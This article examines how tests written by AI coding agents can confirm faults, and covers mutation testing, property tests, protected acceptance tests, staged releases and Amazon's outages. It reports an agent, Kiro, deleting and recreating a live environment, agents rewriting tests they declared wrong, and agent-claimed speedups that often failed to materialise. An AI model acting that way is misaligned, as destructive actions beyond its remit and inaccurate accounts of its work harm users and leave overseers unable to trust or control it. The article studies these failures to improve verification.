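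Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes, comparing the old and new code. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. All 30 had changed a test, so these fixes probably came with more evidence than usual. The 9 failures are unlikely to show up as reverts, because nobody has a reason to undo a fix that makes no noticeable difference.

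Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of these changes may be harmless, but caching, the technique the agents used most, shows how they can matter. A cache stores a result so that the program doesn't have to work it out again. Suppose an agent speeds up the shop's delivery price calculation by storing one price for each parcel weight. If the tests only cover deliveries to Spain, they will pass, but a customer in Norway may get the Spanish price.

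Even a performance test may not check the agent's claim. Devin sped up a slow function in the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that a job that had taken about 6 seconds now took about 70 milliseconds. It added a test that failed if the job took more than 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. The project merged the fix a little over an hour after Devin opened the pull request, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would fail if the job took 6 seconds again. But if the job really takes 70 milliseconds, it could become 14 times slower and still pass, even with a 1-second limit.

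A tighter limit would cause false alarms, because the same code can run at very different speeds on different machines. Qi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who could detect a 10% slowdown on cloud machines only by running the old and new versions on the same machine in random order. A CI job could time both versions repeatedly in this way and compare the results, but it would take far longer than a unit test.

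## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

People wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents never saw them. In everyday work, agents often write tests for their own code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 agent-written pull requests that changed program code and found that 49.6% also changed tests. An agent that misreads a task can repeat the mistake in its test, as in the example of the shop's discount.

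### A test that fails when someone fixes the code

Suppose the online shop has always accepted returns, however late, and now asks its agent to limit them to 30 days. The shop means 30 days from delivery, as its published terms state, but the request doesn't mention this. The agent counts from the day of the order and writes this function and test:

```
def can_return(order, today):
    return (today - order.ordered_on).days <= 30

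def test_late_return_is_refused():
    order = Order(ordered_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 8))
    assert can_return(order, date(2026, 4, 2)) is False
```

The customer ordered on 1 March, received the parcel on 8 March and wants to return it on 2 April. That is 32 days after the order, so the function refuses the return and the test passes. But the shop should accept the return, because 2 April is 25 days after delivery. If an engineer later replaces `ordered_on` with `delivered_on`, the function correctly accepts the return and the test fails.

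Someone then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. An agent that trusts the test may reintroduce the fault. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that incorrect expectations in agent-written tests can misdirect a repair this way.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and change a test that was right. *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes a build in which the agent declared tests wrong and rewrote them seven times. The agent can be right about this. One test was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish, but it never made the operations race. Zilberfeld, who teaches software testing, doesn't normally read the logs and had to ask Claude to search them for these decisions. A test run gives a definite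 pass or fail, but deciding whether the test or the code is wrong takes judgement, and usually nobody checks the agent's decision.

### How often generated tests confirm a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured the problem by generating 60,780 faulty versions of the code in 145 merged pull requests. Each version had one small change, such as a reversed comparison or a different constant. The pull requests came from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

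They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, because a team probably wouldn't merge a change that fails its tests. They also discarded faults that a language model couldn't expose in eight attempts, since some small changes don't affect what a program does.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then received the old code, the faulty new code and the diff. It had six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct version, which the model had never seen:

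| What the test does | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Misses the difference | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails regardless | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that confirmed the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. Test generators normally make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code, which discards every test that reveals a fault. Of the tests such a tool would have kept, between 11% and 29% confirmed the fault, depending on the project.

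In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the code with its defaults raised an error, and the generated test expected that error. A reviewer who read the test might well have noticed the problem, since code shouldn't normally fail on its own default settings, but one who saw only that all tests had passed would have had no reason to look. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that confirmed a fault expected an error of some kind.

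Secondary accounts have made these results sound broader than they are. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 8% to 17% of model-written tests pass on broken code and fail when someone fixes it, "surviving undetected in up to 91 percent of subsequent releases". The 8% to 17% figure applies only when the code already contains a fault that the existing tests missed. If one change in 20 had such a fault, and the rates were otherwise the same, about 0.4% to 0.8% of all generated tests would behave this way.

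The second figure covers later pull requests, not releases. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through as many as 49 of them. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A generated test began to detect its fault in only 7 of 2,480 cases. The projects' own developers sometimes added a test that detected the fault, in 36% of the cases in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

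These faults may be easier or harder to notice than the ones agents make, and the researchers tested only one small model. The long survival is also partly due to the simulation, in which no user ever complains and prompts a repair. But the study shows that a wrong test seldom gets corrected as the code around it changes.

### What a mutation score measures

Planting faults is also a way to measure how much a test suite checks. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small fault, runs the tests and records whether any of them fails. It then repeats this with other faults. If it plants 40 and the tests detect 30, the mutation score is:

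30 ÷ 40 = 75%

For the function `can_return`, suppose the tool plants five faults. It changes `<=` to `<`, changes `<=` to `>=`, raises the limit from 30 to 31, makes the function always accept, and makes it always refuse. Three sets of tests give these results:

| Tests, with days counted from the order | Line coverage | Faults detected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that ignores the result | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
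| Refusal on day 32 (the agent's test) | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| The same, plus acceptance on day 30 and refusal on day 31 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Line coverage is the same in every row because any call runs the function's only line. The mutation score shows that the first test checks nothing and the second doesn't check the boundary.

However, the tests in the last row have a perfect score and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the tool also swapped dates, replacing `ordered_on` with `delivered_on`. That would correct the function, but the agent's test would fail and the tool would count this as another detected fault. A mutation score is calculated on the assumption that the current code is correct, so it can't reveal a fault in the requirement or in the agent's reading of it.

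The score also doesn't account for missing code. If the shop must accept returns of faulty goods after 30 days and the agent forgot this exception, there is no line for it in which to plant a fault.

A single score also doesn't show which kinds of input the tests neglect. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,320 tests that four models had written for 895 complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, average coverage of true and false inputs was above 93%. But the tests tried a missing value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. In the shop, tests like these would probably not include an order that has no delivery date because it hasn't arrived yet.

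Some planted faults don't change what the code does. Since the function counts whole days, `days < 31` is equivalent to `days <= 30`, so no test can detect the change. A person or another model has to remove such cases before the score means much. Mutation testing also takes a lot of machine time because the tool has to rerun tests for each fault.

Even well-established libraries can have tests that miss many faults in recent changes. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, the existing tests detected 59% of the planted faults they could check in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in the part of pandas that reads and writes files.

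### Meta's tests for faults that existing tests miss

Meta has used planted faults to decide which tests to write. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that starts from a fault the company has already had, such as a privacy bug. A language model puts a similar bug into a copy of another part of the code. If all the existing tests still pass, the model writes a new test that passes on the real code and fails on the buggy copy.

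In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from its Android software, including WhatsApp and Messenger. ACH produced 571 tests, about one for every eight planted faults that it judged to change the code's behaviour. Of these tests, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded nearly half. Engineers who reviewed tests for WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of them and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

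These tests protect code from future mistakes, but ACH requires each one to pass on the current code. If ACH ran on the shop's return function, it would treat the use of the order date as correct and could add more tests that enforce it.

### Agents that test from a specification

An agent that writes tests from a specification, without seeing the code, can't copy the code's mistakes. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how thorough such tests are on 165 open-source command-line applications. Each application had a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and an average of 74 faulty versions that each broke one requirement. The agents had to write a complete test suite from the specification alone. In a separate task, they wrote the application, and the researchers ran a reference test suite on it.

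| Model | Mutation score | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program | Cost of writing the tests, per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
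| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Most of the tests expected the right results, but even the best suites missed over 40% of the faults. Uncertainty about the right answer doesn't seem to explain the missed faults. When Sol could also try out the working program, the share of correct tests rose to 98.4%, but the tests' mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

The agents more often left out a necessary input or checked the result too loosely. One application had to search several files, and a faulty version ignored the second file. Sol's test supplied only one file, so the faulty version passed. Another faulty version produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

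Egashira and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify", because verifying was the more demanding task. Nearly three-quarters of the planted faults broke exactly one reference test, and a typical reference suite has 679, so a program with just one of those faults would pass 99.9% of the suite. Opus's own programs failed about 8% of the reference tests, or about 56 in a suite of that size, so the agents' programs had plenty of faults too.

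An agent working from ordinary documentation would probably score lower. When the researchers replaced their detailed specification with the developers' own documents for 30 of the applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, which cost $0.45 per application, to 46.5% at a much higher setting, which cost about $2.40.

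Showing a model which planted faults its tests missed may help more, at least on small programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% with this feedback on two sets of short Java exercises. The agents in TestSuiteBench didn't get this feedback, though Opus planted its own faults while testing 33 of the 165 applications.

### Running the new test on the old code

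One low-effort safeguard is to require an agent's new tests to fail on the code from before the change. FrontierCode has this rule, and the Daily AI in Testing Briefing recommends the same check for everyday CI.

A test has to fail on the old code for the right reason. If it calls a function that the old code doesn't have, it will crash no matter what it checks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) therefore instructs its test-writing agent to make every test fail before the change and pass after it, and doesn't accept a failure caused by a missing import. The check takes one extra build and test run. A team also has to exempt refactoring from this rule, because those tests should pass both before and after.

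This check would approve the shop's faulty test. The old code accepted every return, so the test, which requires a refusal, fails on the old code and passes on the new. Worse, the strict version of the rule would reject the test the shop needs, which requires the shop to accept a return 25 days after delivery, because that test already passes on the old code.

The study by Charoosaei and colleagues suggests that this is common. They took the tests that confirmed planted faults and ran them on the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the old code didn't have the faulty behaviour that the test expected. A check that requires new tests to fail on the old code would therefore probably have accepted nearly all of these tests.

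*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes generating tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. Such a test shows that the change alters some existing behaviour, but not whether the engineer wanted that, so Meta asks the engineer.

The better of Meta's two methods has a model infer the purpose of a change, list what could go wrong and write tests for those risks. It found at least one such test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 4.0% for a method that didn't consider the purpose. Automatic filters then cut the number of tests that people had to examine by about 70%. Over about six weeks, the team sent engineers 41 questions. Eight revealed confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 took only a few minutes each to dismiss. The main drawback is the computing time it takes,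 so Meta runs the system overnight and only on changes that it rates as high risk.

For the shop, this method could produce the test that the old-code check rejects. The engineer would get a message asking whether the shop should now refuse a customer who received the parcel 25 days ago. An engineer who believed the period starts with the order might still say yes, but a particular customer's case is easier to judge than a line of date arithmetic.

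### Property tests and a round trip

Property tests check a general rule against many generated inputs, so they don't need an expected answer for each input. One common rule, the round trip, is that converting a value to another form and back should return the original.

Suppose the shop writes prices as text in a file for its bank and later reads the file back:

```
def to_text(cents):
    return f"{cents // 100}.{cents % 100}"

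def to_cents(text):
    return round(float(text) * 100)

@given(st.integers(0, 1_000_000))
def test_round_trip(cents):
    assert to_cents(to_text(cents)) == cents
```

The first function turns 7250 cents into "72.50", which the second correctly reads as 7250. But the first drops the zero before the 5 when it converts 7205 cents, producing "72.5", which the second also reads as 7250. The fault affects the 9 in every 100 amounts that end in 01 to 09 cents, so an agent that tests only €72.50 will miss it.

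The property test uses Hypothesis, which tries 100 inputs by default. If it picked amounts evenly at random, the chance of hitting the fault would be:

1 − 0.91¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.99%

Hypothesis then looks for a simpler input that also fails. Here it would probably report that 1 cent comes back as 10 cents. Nobody had to work out the expected text for any amount.

Tests written by agents find real bugs. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a Claude agent write property tests for 100 Python packages. One function in a package for Amazon's cloud was meant to split a collection of data into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be put back together and found that the function kept returning the first chunk.

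The agent filed 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% of them valid, which works out to about $9.93 per real bug. The cost per real bug is probably a little higher across all the reports, because the sample came from the 80% that a model had rated highest. The figure also excludes the time people spent separating real bugs from false alarms.

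Agents have since used the method on programs that are harder to test, such as databases and compilers. Naziri, Qin and colleagues filed 180 bug reports on ten large programs for *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026). Forty-four duplicated other people's reports. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest.

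A property can still be too weak to catch a bug. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that loses some of its items. The function passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order, so a second property has to check that every item is still there.

A property can also be wrong. Maaz and colleagues' agent assumed that a date function should always place Easter on a Sunday. The function sometimes returned another day for the older Julian calendar, and the maintainers said this was intended. The generated inputs in a property test don't share the agent's bias, and Osmani argues that such tests therefore help guard against this bias. But the agent usually writes the property, so its bias can still affect the test.

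The round trip has this weakness too. Suppose the agent mistakes "72.5" for 72 euros and 5 cents and writes `to_cents` accordingly. Every price then comes back from the round trip unchanged, but the bank reads "72.5" as €72.50.

To test the return period, an agent might check that if the shop accepts a return on one day, it would also have accepted it on any earlier day. The faulty function passes this test. Testing the property that customers can return anything they've had for 30 days or less would expose the fault almost at once, and an agent could take that rule from the shop's published terms. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation.

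### A different author for the tests

A team can also have a different agent or a person write the tests. The simplest way is to use the same model in a new session that contains the task description but not the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the benefit on faulty programs written by models, using five models and three sets of programming exercises. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new session from the description alone detected about 25%.

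The models seem to rely on code whenever they can see it. When a model had the code, adding the task description raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests didn't close the gap, although the second technique produced the most tests. Line coverage averaged above 95% for every model in both workflows, so measuring it would not have revealed the gap.

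New sessions still missed three-quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by keeping, for each exercise, the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, so new sessions may catch a larger share of ordinary faults.

Adding tests written by another company's model helps only a little. In TestSuiteBench, Opus's tests missed 5,546 of the 12,130 planted faults, and adding the suites from Gemini and Sol caught only 550 of those, or about 10%. These two weaker models each detected about 38% of all faults, so if their misses had been independent of Opus's and of each other's, they would have caught about 62% of what Opus missed. The models tend to miss the same faults, which is the positive covariance from the first section. A second model would also add running costs and more tests to maintain.

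The information given to a second test author probably matters more than who that author is. A human tester or another model that sees only the shop's request to limit returns to 30 days may also count from the order date. Either would be more likely to choose the right start date after reading the published terms.

### Acceptance tests that agents can't change

The last remedy is to give people control over acceptance tests, which define what a finished change must do. A person decides the expected results, an agent can write the code that runs the tests, and the merge gate blocks any change to the expected results that a person hasn't approved. StrongDM goes further by hiding its scenarios from the agent.

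Requiring a person to approve every change to an existing test would interrupt agents often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that adding a test is largely self-contained, but changing or deleting one requires knowing what it checks and why. That is a good reason to involve a person. But *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* covers 4,882 agent-written pull requests, including some that changed only tests, and 1,500 of them modified an existing test. A person would have to approve about 31% of the pull requests for that reason alone. Applying the rule only to a small set of acceptance tests would interrupt agents less often, but they could still weaken the other tests.

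For returns, the protected part could be a short table:

| Ordered | Delivered | Return requested | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 March | 2 April | Yes |
| 1 March | 8 March | 7 April | Yes |
| 1 March | 8 March | 8 April | No |

The agent's code would fail on the first two rows. The table also helps before anyone runs it, because a person who fills in both dates has to decide which one counts. Someone has to spend time on each new rule, and any later change to it has to wait for that person's approval.

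The protection depends on people paying attention. ploeh blog's *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) says effective code review takes concentration, not a quick scan of dozens of files. If an agent drafts the table and a person approves it without working out the expected results, those results still come from the agent. Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to compare a test's expected values with the specification or the pull request description, not with what the code currently returns.

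Even a careful person can have the rule wrong. If the manager who owns the table also believes that the 30 days start with the order, he or she will enter "No" in the first two rows. The agent's code will pass, and a reviewer with the same belief will approve it. Every automated check in this section could then pass unless one drew on the published terms. The shop would probably learn of the fault from a customer who had read those terms.

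## Amazon's outages: failures that pre-merge tests do not reach

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had outages in its cloud business and on its shopping site, and the Financial Times linked several of them to AI tools. Amazon disputes much of that reporting. The causes the two sides describe include excessive permissions, bad advice and a faulty deployment, and tests that run before a merge can miss all three. Neither side describes an agent writing faulty code that passed its tests.

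### December 2025: an agent with access to a live system

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In mid-December 2025, its Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, stopped working in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption on 20 February 2026, and an AWS spokesperson confirmed it to Reuters the same day.

GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

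Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). It says the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand, and that no customer asked about the interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. So either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned those requests off, but Amazon didn't say which in its reply.

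The two accounts are compatible. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both an agent that chose to delete a live environment and a role that allowed the deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the role's permissions. AWS now requires peer review for access to production systems, which addresses both causes.

The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

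### March 2026: four incidents in a week

At about 2 p.m. New York time on 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site began to fail. Shoppers couldn't check out, saw prices change, and couldn't open product pages or their past orders. Reuters reported that complaints on the outage-tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. (Rooprai, 2026). Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

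The Financial Times counted four serious incidents on the site that week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

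Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls even this incident's cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's mistake do more damage than they should have. This defines "cause" narrowly, since the engineer was following the tool's advice.

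The note and Amazon's reply conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's count covers a few incidents from one week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code, because it includes cases where an engineer changes a setting on an agent's advice.

Reports also conflict over whether Amazon made senior approval mandatory. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both that report and Amazon's denial. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* presents the rule as part of Treadwell's message, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the extra senior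 reviews as fact. CNBC reported a different plan, to add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon's reply doesn't mention that plan.

Both sides agree that AI tools were involved in December, that a role had excessive permissions, and that Cost Explorer failed in one region. They also agree that a deployment broke the shopping site on 5 March and that an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice in one of the incidents discussed at the meeting. The deletion, the 13 hours and the longer pattern of AI-related incidents come from the newspaper's sources and documents. It isn't established that the bad advice caused the six-hour outage, or that the rule on senior approval ever took effect.

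### Which tests could have caught the failures

No test before a merge would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, because Kiro was acting directly on a live system. A test of the role might have helped. It would try the deletion in a copy of the environment with an ordinary engineer's permissions, and fail if the deletion succeeded. Teams more often test that people can do what they need to do, and a role with too many permissions passes those tests.

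Stripe's arrangement would also have prevented the deletion, since its agents can't reach production services. A smoke test, a short check that software starts and responds, could only have detected the damage afterwards. Rollback might not have worked either, because it needs an earlier version to restore. If the agent deleted the environment, engineers had to rebuild it, which may explain the 13 hours.

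The outage of 5 March is harder to classify, because Amazon hasn't explained what was wrong with the deployment. An online shop's end-to-end tests would normally cover checkout, prices and past orders, which all failed that day. If the new code failed wherever it ran, those tests should have caught it before the merge. If it failed only with live settings, a smoke test after deployment could have caught it. If it failed only under heavy traffic, both kinds of test could have passed, and the team would have needed a load test or a gradual release.

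Tests of code can't check the advice an agent gives an engineer. If the engineer ran a command or changed a setting, a dry run, which lists a command's effects without carrying them out, might have revealed the mistake. A limit on how much of the site one action can change would have contained the damage. Amazon's complaint about its own systems suggests that it had no such limit or one that was too loose.

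### What the test environment leaves out

Even an ordinary code change can pass every test and then fail in production. Suppose the online shop's pricing service reads its discount threshold from a setting. The setting is 5000 cents on the CI machines, but in production someone who thought the unit was euros entered 50, so every basket of 50 cents or more gets 10% off. The tests still pass because they never read the production setting.

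Permissions also differ between CI and production. The shop's agent adds a database table that records why customers return goods. The CI account can write to every table, but the production account can't write to the new one, so every return fails in production until somebody grants that account permission.

Test data is usually tidier than real data. The shop's test customers all have a postcode, but thousands of real accounts were created before the sign-up form asked for one. A new delivery page crashes for those customers. Copying real accounts into the test environment would expose the fault but also give agents access to people's private data.

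A fault may appear only under heavy traffic. Suppose the old checkout code made 5 database queries per order, the new code makes 25, and the database can handle 1,000 a second. A test with one customer takes a few milliseconds longer and passes. At 50 orders a second, the old code would need 250 queries a second, but the new code would need 1,250. The database would fall behind, slowing every page that uses it.

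The order of deployment can also cause failures. Suppose an agent renames the field that carries the price from a shop's checkout page to its payment service. CI tests the new page with the new service, and the tests pass. In production, the shop updates its machines over 20 minutes, and some new pages send the price to machines still running the old payment service, which accepts only the old name. To avoid this, the shop could first release a payment service that accepts both names, then release the new page, and remove support for the old name last. Tests of the finished code don't show whether the team released the parts in that order.

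### From the merge to every customer

Teams can look for these faults after the merge, while few or no customers are using the new version. The shop could release a change in these steps:

1. It installs the new version on a few live machines that don't serve customers yet and runs a smoke test. The test uses live settings and permissions, so if it includes a €40 basket and a return, it will catch the wrong threshold and the missing permission.
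2. It sends 1% of customers to the new version and keeps each of them there, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of an order. This is called a canary release. The new version now handles real accounts, including some without postcodes.
3. Monitoring software compares the old and new versions over the same minutes. It tracks errors, response times and business figures such as orders per customer. Comparing both at the same time keeps a busy evening from making the new version look worse than it is.
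4. If the new version exceeds a limit that the team set in advance, the release software sends everyone back to the old one, which is still running. Otherwise it raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%.
5. Monitoring continues after the full release, because some faults take hours to develop or need the full traffic.

The slow checkout is a fault of that last kind. With 1% of customers on the new version, the database gets 260 queries a second instead of 250, which nobody would notice. With half of them on it, the database gets 750, still within its limit. It fails only when more than 75% of customers are on the new version, so a team that stopped watching at 50% would miss the problem.

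Monitoring also misses failures that don't change the metrics it tracks. When the payment service charged €7,200 instead of €72, it reported a successful payment, so the error rate stayed the same. An alarm on the average charge would have gone off. Amazon's customers saw prices change on 5 March, and a page with a wrong price can load without an error.

Rollback doesn't undo wrong charges, and it isn't always possible. If the new version has deleted a column from the database, the old version may no longer run. Teams therefore often leave an unused column in place until they are sure they won't need to roll back.

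### One error an hour

A release to 1% of customers can be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests an hour and the new version fails on 1 request in 1,000:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 error an hour

A full release would produce 100 errors an hour. If the old version never failed, a single error would raise suspicion. The chance of seeing at least one is 63% in the first hour and 95% within three hours.

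Most services already produce some errors. If the old version fails on 1 request in 1,000 and the new fault adds another 1 in 1,000, the canary produces about two errors an hour instead of one. Random variation can easily hide that difference or produce one like it. The team would have to wait about ten hours to catch the doubling about 80% of the time while stopping no more than 5% of sound releases.

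With 10% of customers on the new version, the same test would take one hour. Either way, the fault would cause about ten extra failed requests before the team had enough evidence. For a rare fault, releasing the new version to fewer customers mostly delays discovery without reducing the number of failures.

Releasing to a small share of traffic is much more useful against a severe fault. If the new version fails every request it receives and the monitoring takes five minutes to react, about 83 requests fail at a 1% share, compared with more than 8,300 at full release. A team can therefore start at 1% to catch severe faults and move fairly soon to a larger share that reveals rarer ones.

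A low error rate can also hide a fault that is severe for a few people. One failed request in 1,000 could mean that every customer has a small chance of an error, or that customers without a postcode can never place an order. Grouping errors by message and by customer would show which is happening.

Waiting becomes harder as agents produce more changes. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to figures quoted in the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). At the September rate, about 12,500 changes would merge during a ten-hour wait, though spread across many pieces of software. If a release with hundreds of changes fails, the team has to work out which one caused the failure, and a rollback removes all of them. The Claude Code team uses flags that can each turn off a single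 feature, which avoids some of these problems.

Spotify has also had to expand its checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its quality controls after the increase in code changes. It changed its testing, its ability to roll back changes, and its observability, meaning how well engineers can tell from logs and measurements what the software is doing.

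### Whether AI use brings more production failures

Amazon's outages don't show whether AI makes failures more common, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without it. The company said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Wider evidence comes from *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the latest annual report from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. The report uses survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It also has outside sponsors.

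DORA found that people who used AI more reported more unstable software delivery than otherwise similar people in similar conditions. They also reported being more effective. DORA measures instability by the change failure rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, the share that are unplanned fixes for problems in production. RedMonk (2025) notes that the link between AI use and delivery speed went from negative to positive in a year, while the link with instability remained.

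These results are correlations between survey answers. A team under pressure might both use more AI and break more things. DORA reports the size of the effect in standard deviations, as its lead, Nathen Harvey, explained to TechTarget, so it is hard to translate into outages. According to Coelho's interview, 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an AI agent, so the report provides little evidence about teams that let agents merge code based on test results.

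Google has since ended the annual survey, and there will be no 2026 edition, according to Waydev, which sells engineering analytics. In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that in DORA's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If the company also doubled its deployments from 100 to 200 a month, monthly failures would rise from 5 to 12. The 6% is a figure from the model, not a measurement of failures at real companies.

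7ynk3r also attributes to DORA a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, and says that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. Both figures could describe the same incidents only if the number of merged pull requests had fallen by more than half, but Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that it rose 98% with AI coding assistants. The percentages may be averages across companies or come from different groups of companies, and they don't show that outages tripled.

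The measurement company DX found more variation between companies. In its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, which covers the second quarter of 2026, many organisations' change failure rates rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX says AI amplified this volatility but didn't create it. Engineers found code easier to maintain but were less confident about changing it.

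OpenAI's team found that agents copy both good and bad code, which may explain the variation. In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the podcaster Viktor Farcic argues that agents copy flaky tests too. A team with good tests and careful releases might then gain from AI while another team gets worse, and an industry average would hide both.

Two surveys from late 2026 are also worrying, but they measure different things. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the October survey for Undo, which sells software for finding the causes of failures. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo benefits if companies believe this, and a survey is weaker evidence than a record of incidents.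 The November survey, described in Cawley's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026), covered how widely teams release AI-generated code and whether verification "has not kept pace". Such a gap would be a reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't show how many occur.

The change failure rate also combines failures from faulty code, wrong settings and badly ordered releases. If it rises, a team has to sort its incidents by cause to tell whether it needs better tests, tighter permissions or slower releases.
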